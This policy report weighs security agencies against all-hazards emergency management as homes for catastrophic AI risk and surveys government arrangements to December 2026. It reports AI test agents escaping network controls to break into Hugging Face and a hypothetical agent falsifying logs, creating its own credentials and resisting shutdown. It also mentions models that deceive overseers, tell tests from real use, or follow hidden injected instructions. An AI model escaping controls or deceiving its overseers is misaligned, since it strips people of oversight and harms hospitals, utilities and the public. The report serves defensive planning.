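# Who should manage catastrophic AI risk: security agencies or all-hazards emergency management

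## What it means to give AI risk an institutional home

Governments usually put one public body in charge of each large danger. A health ministry leads on epidemics, a nuclear regulator oversees reactors, and police and intelligence services deal with terrorism. The body that holds the lead responsibility, the budget and the legal authority for a risk is its *institutional home*. Advanced artificial intelligence is a newer danger, and people disagree about which body should take the lead on it, partly because the harm it might do resembles several older kinds of harm.

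A winter blackout across a whole region could happen because a storm brought down power lines, a saboteur cut them, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little or no human oversight) tripped the wrong part of the grid while balancing supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists energy management among the settings where an agent's failure could do harm before anyone has a chance to step in. Hospitals would need the same generators and fuel in all three cases, but different people would have to deal with the cause: line crews for the storm, police for the saboteur, and someone with the knowledge and authority to shut off the agent.

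Relief often has to start before anyone knows the cause of a failure. Saboteurs attacked Germany's power grid by fairly primitive means around the start of September 2026, according to the technology site Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). Two months later the United States had a run of failures whose cause was disputed. On Friday 13 November the aviation regulator grounded flights across the country for more than four hours, and *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) reported about 12,000 cancellations. Microsoft's email service had failed the day before, and the following Monday customers of several large banks had trouble reaching their accounts. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, then told Fox News about an unnamed contact's theory that AI was responsible. Transport officials blamed an upgrade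 to the regulator's ageing network, and Microsoft denied any link to AI. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had told Mullin that it saw no sign of an attack and no connection among the failures, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). The AI theory remains unproven, but stranded passengers needed the same help whatever the cause.

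### Catastrophe, misuse, accident and loss of control

An event is *catastrophic*, whatever its cause, when it does more harm than the services that handle ordinary emergencies can manage, and a catastrophic risk is the chance of such an event. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a similar threshold in its *Terrorism Incident Annex to the Federal Response Plan* (1997), which assumed that a nuclear, biological or chemical attack on a large city could overwhelm many local and state governments almost immediately, and perhaps the federal government too. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical AI example in which users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model and develop biological weapons with its help.

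*Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. In November 2026 the FBI, the main US federal police and domestic intelligence service, warned about ARTEX, a hacking tool that uses a language model to automate a break-in from reconnaissance to data theft. According to the bulletin, quoted in Sunnucks (2026), *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*, criminals had used the tool since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

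An *accident* is harm from an AI system that no person intended. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its unreleased models could hack. The agents got round the controls that should have kept them off the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran code on dozens of its servers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). The intrusion exposed a limited amount of private data. Neither this case nor ARTEX comes near the catastrophic threshold, but together they are real examples of the two kinds of cause.

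*Loss of control* is a stronger condition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. By that definition, it has not happened, and experts disagree sharply about whether it could. Some think it implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as severe as human extinction. The July break-in does not meet the definition, because OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents and said so publicly two days after noticing it.

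A concrete example has to be hypothetical. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, begins extracting payments that look like consulting fees, and sends the firm falsified logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing. The original developer cannot switch the adapted agent off.

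Colgan and colleagues treat loss of control separately because misuse and ordinary failure both have an owner whom the state can order to act.

The categories still overlap. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or database that the agent reads. If that happened to the agent on the grid, the blackout would look like an accident until an investigator found the hidden instructions.

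### The six functions

Looking after such a risk involves at least six functions, and they call for rather different people.

*Assessing the risk* means working out what harm AI systems could do, how severe it could be and how likely it is. This job can be given to scientists who have no official powers. Bengio and colleagues, for example, drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and made no policy recommendations.

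*Testing and setting rules* means examining systems and deciding what developers must do before and after release. A technical institute or a regulator is the natural candidate. Testing is getting harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Wasil and colleagues want auditors inside the AI companies, much as regulators station resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

*Detecting and warning* means noticing that something has gone wrong and telling those who need to know. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI detected the unusual activity on 19 July. Governments may therefore depend on companies and their staff for warnings. In one scenario described by Wasil and colleagues, worried employees at an AI company have something to report but do not know whom in government to call. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a hotline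 with trained staff and regular official interviews of developers' employees.

*Investigating the cause* can be police work or engineering. US officials traced the grounding of flights in November to a router installation in Arkansas, a matter for network specialists. If the cause had been terrorism, the investigation would have fallen to the Attorney General, who leads criminal investigations of terrorist acts and threats under a presidential directive quoted in the *Terrorism Incident Law Enforcement and Investigation Annex* (2004).

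*Stopping the event* means ending the cause while it is still doing harm. Colgan and colleagues set out a ladder of six steps for an AI system that has escaped control:

1. The developer, or the firm running the system, detects and monitors the activity.
2. The developer or the cloud provider disconnects the system from the network and revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
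4. The data centre operator shuts down the building.
5. The authorities compel network companies to cut the building off.
6. A utility, the grid operator or the government cuts the electricity.

Private companies hold most of these switches. The government gets involved late, and Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly. Even if officials did cut it, backup generators might keep the machines running, as they did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection.

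*Relief and recovery* means treating the injured, keeping essential services going and rebuilding what broke. After a cyberattack, this includes restoring systems from offline backups.

A government can assign each function to a different institution. It could leave assessment to scientists, testing to a standards office, investigation to the police and relief to the disaster agency. It would still need a *lead agency*, the body named in advance to direct the response to one kind of emergency (in Britain, the lead government department). Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 that this role was unclear in the United States. They asked the government to settle which department does what, since an AI emergency could cross the usual boundaries between departments.

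### Security agencies and emergency management

Two kinds of institution have the strongest claims to these functions. A *security agency*'s main task is to detect and defeat hostile actors; the term covers intelligence, defence, counter-terrorism and national-security policing. *Emergency management* is the public work of mitigating, preparing for, responding to and recovering from disasters. Countries vary, but the two usually differ as follows.

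| | Security agency | Emergency management |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Find hostile actors and stop them | Limit the harm from disasters of any cause |
| Legal powers | Surveillance, search, arrest, sometimes force | Disaster declarations, relief money, coordination of other bodies |
| Staff | Investigators, intelligence analysts, tactical teams | Planners, logistics and relief staff, engineers |
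| Information | Intelligence and case files, much of it secret | Hazard maps, damage reports and local assessments, mostly open |
| Partners | Police, armed forces, allied services | Local government, utilities, hospitals, charities, households |

American practice in the 1990s shows how differently security agencies and emergency managers can work. The FBI kept its plans for nuclear, chemical and biological incidents classified, and its policy was to involve only the federal agencies whose help it requested. Its reports during an incident were "law enforcement sensitive", so FEMA arranged for staff with access to read them and forward the information the relief effort needed.

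FEMA gets its information largely from communities, which assess the dangers they think likely and their ability to cope, and it publishes the results. FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* shows that cyberattacks had topped the list of likely threats every year since 2019, while four of the five dangers that would strain communities most were natural, such as earthquakes and hurricanes. The report's main findings include AI, chiefly as a tool that helps adversaries launch more damaging attacks with less warning.

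The two also differ over when to warn the public, because an attacker who learns that the authorities are watching may well change plans, while a hurricane is unaffected by the forecast. HSToday's *Integrating Preparatory Consequence Management and Law Enforcement Operations During Left of Boom* calls the considerations "profoundly different" ("left of boom" is jargon for the time before an attack).

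Emergency managers divide their work into four phases, a scheme that TechTarget traces to a 1979 guide by the US National Governors Association. *Mitigation* reduces a risk for the long term; the City of Irvine, in California, gives building codes and levees as examples. *Preparedness* covers plans, training, drills and supplies. *Response* is the immediate effort to save lives and prevent further damage. *Recovery* is the slow return to normal, or to something sturdier. FEMA's *Mitigation and the Emergency Management Cycle* explains that mitigation can happen at any point, for instance while a town rebuilds after a flood. FEMA also cites an estimate that each dollar of federal mitigation grants saves up to six dollars, but that figure comes from natural hazards and shouldn't be applied to AI.

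For the blackout, mitigation might mean dividing the grid's computer network into sections, so that a fault in one does not spread. Preparedness might mean practising manual control. Both build *resilience*, a society's ability to absorb a shock, keep essential services running and recover. Bengio and colleagues list such measures for AI but report that there is little concrete evidence on how well any of them works against AI risks.

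The *all-hazards approach* underlies the four phases. It means planning around the capabilities that many kinds of disaster require, whatever their cause. Despite its name, it doesn't involve writing a plan for every hazard. The Rural Health Information Hub, an American advice service, describes it as building the capacity to face a broad range of emergencies, and gives the example of a hot-air balloon crash in Caldwell County, Texas. Few counties would have reason to write a plan for balloon crashes, so Caldwell County used its general arrangements for an event with many deaths.

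### Crisis management and consequence management

Counter-terrorism planners had to make security agencies and emergency managers work together, and they did it with a distinction that is also important for AI. They separated *crisis management*, which stops the cause of an emergency, from *consequence management*, which limits and repairs its effects. In the United States Government's *Interagency Domestic Terrorism Concept of Operations Plan* (2001), six departments and agencies agreed that the FBI would lead crisis management, which included intelligence, surveillance, negotiation, forensics and making a weapon safe, and that FEMA would lead consequence management, which included public health, essential services and emergency relief.

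The law also separated the two. The federal government had primary authority to prevent and respond to terrorism, while state and local governments had primary authority over its consequences, with federal help as required.

Both efforts could run at the same time. FEMA was responsible for managing consequences throughout, but the FBI had the overall lead until the Attorney General transferred it to FEMA. The planners expected conflicts because both efforts might need the same aircraft or technical teams. The FBI's commander at the scene and the senior FEMA official had to settle these conflicts immediately or get a decision from higher officials.

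An AI accident fits this scheme awkwardly. A storm requires little crisis management because nobody can stop it, while a terrorist attack requires a great deal, and the police are in charge of it. Somebody could also stop a malfunctioning AI agent, but there may be no crime or suspect, and a private company probably controls the means of shutting it down. In most countries, it is clear who is responsible for relief after such an event, but not who is responsible for stopping it.

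### The positions and the points of dispute

One position would give catastrophic AI risk to the security agencies, which are already tasked with finding and stopping dangerous actors. Another would give it to all-hazards emergency management, which already prepares for floods, pandemics and blackouts. A third would divide the functions among existing bodies, or create a new body for some or all of them.

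The two sides disagree on four points. Supporters of the all-hazards view fear *crowding-out*, in which a security agency's focus on enemies draws money and attention away from other dangers. The second point is whether one organisation can handle both *attacks and accidents*, since it would have to treat a criminal very differently from a faulty machine. The third is *planning without known likelihoods*, because governments often rank dangers by probability, and there is no agreed probability for loss of control in particular. The fourth is *secrecy*, which can keep a dangerous method from attackers but can also prevent a warning from reaching the hospital or power company that needs it.

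## Where governments have placed the responsibility so far

The United States had no clear lead agency for an AI emergency in 2024. By December 2026, it had an intelligence chief coordinating AI policy, an intelligence agency deciding which models had dangerous hacking abilities, and a task force of prosecutors. Britain had moved its AI testing institute into the department that also runs its crisis management, China had added AI to its general emergency plan, and the European Union had written incident reporting into law. In all four, the people who already respond to floods and fires would still be mainly responsible for relief after an AI disaster.

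### The American testing centre

The main civil testing centre for AI in the United States began as a scientific office, the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a pivot away from "safety". NIST later dropped "safety" from the name of a companion consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. The consortium still has a working group on chemical and biological security, so its work still covers some of the most serious dangers.

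Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model could do for a criminal who had got round them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, but they are voluntary, and CAISI cannot forbid a release.

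Some of these tests require knowledge that a standards office lacks. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know how such weapons work, and most of that knowledge is secret. CAISI therefore convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from across government who can take part in its evaluations. When NIST formed the group in November 2024, its members included the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, a network that includes the country's nuclear weapons designers. Commerce runs the programme, and the laboratories contribute expertise. Homeland Security also joined, but the only part of the department NIST named was CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

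The centre got its third name in autumn 2026, when CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" on their websites and in other official communications. Existing regulations, contracts and grants did not have to change, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November and kept the same programmes.

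A reported transfer of staff could matter more than the new name. The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, while the centre itself stayed in the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the planned move.

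### What the security agencies gained in June

An executive order of 2 June 2026 did much more than September's to settle who does what. Trump was due to sign a nearly identical order in May, but he called off the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology figures lobbied against it overnight (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The signed order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, a central role in testing new models.

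The Treasury, the Defense Department, the NSA and CISA develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and set the score that should cause concern. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) explains that the NSA's director then determines whether a particular model has crossed that threshold. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can agree to give the government early access and can open the model to trusted partners, so that the people who defend power companies or banks can use it before attackers do.

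Developers take part voluntarily. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences or clearance before release, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* treats this as one of the order's main features. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order alongside Trump's removal of Biden-era AI policies, so the restraint was deliberate. An intelligence agency can label a model dangerous, but the label does not oblige anyone to withhold it.

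The "covered" label is also based only on cyber capability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping someone grow a pathogen could fail to qualify. CAISSI's wider national-security tests might catch such a model. CAISSI is supposed to be the industry's main contact, but its parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role in designing the classified benchmark.

In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency has run an AI Security Center since 2023, mainly to protect AI systems from attack. The June order gave the NSA's director a different kind of job, which is to make a formal judgement about commercial products.

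The same order gave practical work to two civilian departments. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which government and companies coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. This is unusual work for a finance ministry, and the NSA, the Defense Department and Homeland Security advise the Treasury on it. CISA, part of Homeland Security, protects the civilian side of government and helps states, localities and critical infrastructure operators get defensive tools.

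CISA can give binding orders, though only to civilian federal agencies. On 10 June it directed them to stop relying mainly on fixed severity scores when dealing with software flaws, partly citing the speed at which AI now finds and exploits them. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls this the clearest enforceable measure for civilian agencies since the June order. The same article questions whether small local bodies could staff and safely run the advanced tools that CISA is supposed to offer them. For example, a county hospital may get a powerful vulnerability scanner but have nobody who can use it.

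A presidential memorandum that month directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By midsummer, an AI company that wanted to talk to the federal government about a dangerous model could reasonably have called Commerce, the NSA, CISA, the FBI or the intelligence director's office.

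### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate this work. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the consumer-protection and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

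The Force's legal origin is a little unclear. An ExecutiveGov article on the Justice Department traces it to the September order, but another ExecutiveGov article, on the Pentagon renaming, describes it as a later step. The second account fits the dates better, since Trump announced the Force five days after signing the order, which was largely about terminology.

With Clayton at the top, an intelligence chief is the most prominent official in American AI policy. He has an unusual background for an intelligence chief. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) during Trump's first term, and he has pointed to the risk-management methods of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for AI. Critics object to an intelligence chief in this role mainly because of secrecy. The group's membership is broader than Clayton's own post suggests. It includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense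 Secretary Pete Hegseth, along with two outside participants, former AI adviser David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice.

Most of what is known about the charter comes from press reports, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* brings several of them together. The Force is to examine AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, along with biological threats and dangers to the water supply. It has 120 days to send Trump a report, which is also supposed to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do. The Force will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards, a question that bears directly on detection and warning.

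The members held their first official meeting on 15 October, where they adopted the charter and started the 120-day clock, which puts the deadline around 12 February 2027. They also agreed to commission a separate study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and what they called "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

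Michael, the Pentagon official, got the job of building a system for laboratories to report incidents, so that the government would hear early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and similar problems. Clayton, the intelligence chief, and Cairncross, the cyber director, took charge of a working group to follow up on the White House accord, which AI executives had signed in September, voluntarily pledging to prevent such incidents.

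The Force's first case, however, looked much more like an accident than an attack. A test model belonging to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had submitted visa applications. Stan reports that the Force's leaders responded by publicly warning AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or weak corrective action. An intelligence-led body was therefore already dealing with faulty AI systems, although no statute allowed it to punish companies that failed to report incidents.

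Democrats in Congress quickly pointed out that weakness. Representative Lori Trahan said the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. The timetable partly supports their complaint. The Force had to write a report and build a reporting system, and until Congress legislates, the companies decide what to send.

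The latest developments are about the accord. On 3 December members of the Force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and settled dates with them, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put internal controls in place. The controls are supposed to keep models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
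- By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They will also aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

These promises are aimed at events like the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test. If the companies keep their promises, much of the detection work will happen inside the firms, under auditors the firms have hired. At the same meeting, officials repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, a small example of the Force's members assessing a risk for the public.

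### The prosecutors' task force

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche had created by a memorandum of 13 October. It is separate from Clayton's similarly named Force and serves as the department's main contact with it. According to a National Law Review analysis of the memorandum, the task force's stated targets are foreign states and the groups they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct.

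Under the memorandum, the task force organises the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI, resolves overlaps when two offices are investigating the same thing, and recommends enforcement priorities. It handles contact with the Force and other agencies, and drafts guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's compliance programme. It also absorbs an earlier AI task force, formed in January to challenge state AI laws in court.

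The task force's members come from the FBI, the National Security Division and several other parts of the Justice Department, including those for fraud and antitrust. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this in an emergency, such as when the public is in imminent danger or evidence might disappear. National Law Review doubts the process will avoid delays, because extra notifications tend to slow investigations even when they don't require approval.

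The United States therefore has a fairly clear investigator for misuse, but not for accidents. If an AI agent trips part of the power grid through its own error, there may be no crime to investigate, and the memorandum does not assign anyone to find out why the agent failed. Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss, a co-chair of the task force, said the Justice Department would press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov. Prosecutors can do that by threatening lawsuits, but working out why a model misbehaved takes other skills.

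### FEMA's missing seat

FEMA, the federal disaster agency, is not among the reported members of the Super Intelligence Force or the offices listed in the Justice task force. The June order gave its work to CISA, the Treasury, NIST and the defence agencies, not to FEMA. The Force will coordinate with FEMA's parent department, Homeland Security, among other bodies, so FEMA's planners might be heard through the department, though this is a weaker position than membership.

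The reported charter lists emergency services as a sector that AI might endanger, alongside farming and transport. The Force could study how a cyberattack would disable ambulance dispatch without asking anyone who runs disaster relief what warning they would need. FEMA would still have its ordinary duties if an AI event caused a disaster.

### Britain's institute moves to the centre

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, building it from an earlier government taskforce on advanced models. The institute tests models and studies their dangers, but ministers said at the outset that it was not a regulator. Like its American counterpart, it depends largely on developers' willingness to give it access.

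In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. It would also work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal uses of AI. The change brought the institute closer to the work of security agencies, but it remained a research body in a science department.

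On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up that department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. So did responsibility for AI strategy and for the civil service's own use of AI. Telecoms policy went to the culture department, and science and technology went to a renamed business department, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). An AI incident that disabled phone networks would therefore involve at least two departments from the start.

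The Cabinet Office also contains the resilience staff, who prepare Britain for emergencies and compile the national risk register, and a crisis unit that supports COBR, the committee in which ministers meet during an emergency. The institute's testers now share a department with the people who would have to act on a serious warning from them, but the two groups may not work together. The July announcement does not mention resilience or crisis work in connection with the institute. It links the move to AI adoption, and the new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to drive strategy and pursue growth.

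In September Jade Leung, who had been the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time posts to become the institute's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) therefore establishes a personal link between the institute and the strategy team, but none with the emergency planners. This later appointment also suggests that the institute sits alongside the resilience and crisis units, without showing that it works with them. There may be private contacts or joint exercises that the Cabinet Office has not announced.

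Other British bodies cover some of the remaining functions under arrangements that are not specific to AI. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, takes reports of cyber incidents and helps victims, while the police and the National Crime Agency investigate crimes. Local councils, health services and the emergency services handle relief under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

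The same Act might help stop an event. It lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when something threatens serious damage to human welfare, whatever the cause. Such damage includes disruption to energy, communications or health services. In principle, the regulations could force a data centre to shut down a runaway system. Ministers would first have to satisfy themselves that existing law was inadequate or too slow, and Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them. The powers were written for emergencies in general, so someone would have to work out under pressure how to use them against software.

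### China's general emergency plan

China went further than the other three in bringing AI into all-hazards planning, at least on paper. In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, the national cabinet, published a revised national emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and other emergencies. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so officials do not have to decide whether an AI incident was an attack or an accident before treating it as an emergency.

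China's general emergency system works from the bottom up. Under the Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, the county government where an event happens acts first to contain it. If the county can't control the event, it reports upwards, and a higher level of government takes over command. The State Council leads on the most serious national emergencies. The Ministry of Emergency Management, formed in 2018 to combine scattered disaster functions, handles natural disasters and industrial accidents. The police lead on threats to public order, and health authorities lead on epidemics.

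An AI event fits this ladder poorly, because a system running in several data centres at once does not belong to any one county. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would most likely lead the response. It already coordinates the response to network emergencies and reviews generative AI services before they open to the public. Under rules in force since November 2025, network operators must report serious incidents to the authorities within hours, whether the cause is an attack or a software defect. The rules do not cover AI accidents that damage no network, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice to thousands of people.

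Chinese authorities also have an unusually direct way to stop an event. The Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major public-security incident. This comes close to the fifth rung of the shutdown ladder, where authorities compel network companies to cut off a data centre. However, listing AI in a national plan does not show that anyone has rehearsed for an AI emergency. A county official facing a misbehaving model would need technical help that the general plan cannot provide.

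### The European Union's separate channels

The EU divides the work by law. Under its AI Act, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises the general-purpose models that many other products build on. Developers of the most powerful of these, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, grave harm to health and severe disruption of critical infrastructure. US policymakers were still debating in December 2026 whether to require some developers to report such incidents.

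A code of practice from July 2025 defines "undue delay" by setting deadlines for the companies that signed it. They have two days to send a first report if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The five-day deadline applies whether a thief takes a model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, or the model copies them out itself. An attack and an accident of this kind therefore have the same reporting deadline.

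When the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply in full, the makers of those systems will instead report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the harm occurred. High-risk systems include software that helps keep a power grid running safely. If the grid agent in the earlier example ran on a powerful general-purpose model, the system's maker could report a blackout to a national product regulator while the model's developer reported the same blackout to Brussels.

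The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports national cyber teams and helps them cooperate. Those teams, rather than ENISA, normally receive the incident reports that EU law requires from hospitals, energy companies and other essential services. ENISA receives some reports directly under the Cyber Resilience Act, about severe security incidents and actively exploited flaws in digital products. A single hijacked AI agent might therefore trigger several legal reporting duties, with different forms and deadlines.

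Civil protection is even less involved. The EU's Emergency Response Coordination Centre works around the clock to match countries that ask for help with others that can send firefighters, generators or medical teams. It covers disasters of any cause, including terrorism and technological accidents. But the AI Act does not require anyone to send it serious-incident reports, so the centre would probably learn of an AI disaster when an affected country asked for help, as it would with an earthquake.

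The AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine developers that refuse, but this process is slow. It would take a harmful product off the market but do little against an agent that had already copied itself to other people's servers. Member states remain responsible for policing and national security, and for most of the work of cutting a network connection or a power line.

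### Who holds each function

The table shows where responsibility lies as of December 2026. "Empty" means that the arrangements above name no public body for all or part of a function, even if companies or general emergency powers might fill the gap.

| Function | United States | Britain | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk | CAISSI with the Energy Department's laboratories; NSA for hacking ability | AI Security Institute | Cyberspace Administration, for public AI services | AI Office |
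| Testing and setting rules | CAISSI and NSA test by agreement; binding federal rules before release: **empty** | AI Security Institute tests by agreement; binding rules: **empty** | Cyberspace Administration | AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for high-risk systems |
| Detecting and warning | CISA for cyber threats; Pentagon official building a reporting system for laboratories | National Cyber Security Centre for cyber incidents; other AI accidents: **empty** | Cyberspace Administration for network incidents; other AI accidents: **empty** | AI Office and national authorities; national cyber teams |
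| Investigating the cause | FBI and Justice Department for crimes; accidents: **empty** | Police and National Crime Agency for crimes; accidents: **empty** | Police for crimes; accidents: **empty** | National police for crimes; AI Office for breaches by model developers |
| Stopping the event | **Empty** | **Empty** (ministers have general emergency powers) | State Council can approve network limits | Commission can order a model's withdrawal; rapid shutdown: **empty** at EU level |
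| Relief and recovery | FEMA with state and local governments, under general arrangements | Local responders, with support from the Cabinet Office | Local governments and the Ministry of Emergency Management | Member states, with the Emergency Response Coordination Centre on request |

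## The case for security agencies

The case for giving catastrophic AI risk to security agencies rests on five claims. First, hostile people adapt to fixed plans. Second, only staff with security clearances can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Third, some disasters leave no chance of recovery, so the state has to prevent them. Fourth, police and intelligence services already have powers to search, compel and act fast. Fifth, catching a foreign state that is trying to steal a model is intelligence work. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. The people who make them usually leave part of the job to civilian bodies.

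### An early version from 2024

Wasil and colleagues treated AI emergencies as threats to national security and examined three scenarios. In the first, an AI system speeds up its developer's research tenfold. Tests suggest that the system will soon be able to deceive its overseers, and the safety team asks for a pause, but executives fear a less careful rival and continue until they lose control. In the second, a developer stops, but a foreign power steals the model's weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues without the safeguards. The third is the biological weapons case, in which people find a cheap way around a published model's safeguards within months.

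The US government could have failed at several points in these stories. A Biden executive order, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report the results of formal safety tests, but not a worrying ability that an engineer noticed by chance. A junior official who heard about the danger might not have known whom to tell. A senior official might not have seen why software that does AI research was a security matter, and one who did would have had little planning to draw on.

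Later reviews found some of the same gaps. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) called the Trump administration's AI Action Plan a high-level blueprint that left open who had the authority to do what. The Future Society, a non-profit, counts three jurisdictions (California, New York and the EU) that require companies to report AI incidents, but no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. However, CISA's partnership with industry has run tabletop exercises on AI cyber incidents, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

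By December 2026, federal officials had moved at least a little way towards most of the ten recommendations.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Nearest federal step by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular interviews with developers' staff | A memorandum told the FBI and the intelligence director's office to build close relationships with AI companies |
| A hotline with trained staff | A Pentagon official is building a reporting system, but for laboratories rather than worried employees |
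| Government auditors inside companies | Companies promised to hire outside auditors themselves |
| An AI emergency office | The Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy and is writing a report |
| More expertise in government | The TRAINS Taskforce brings national-security experts into model tests |
| Plans for specific emergencies | FEMA's 2024 preparedness report covers AI, chiefly as a tool for attackers |
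| Regular drills | CISA's exercises with industry, on cyber incidents only |
| Protection of model weights | The NSA's AI Security Center, which dates from 2023, helps protect AI systems |
| A clear division of duties | Orders and memoranda assign cyber testing and prosecution, but not accidents |
| International coordination | American and allied cyber agencies issued a joint warning in June 2026 |

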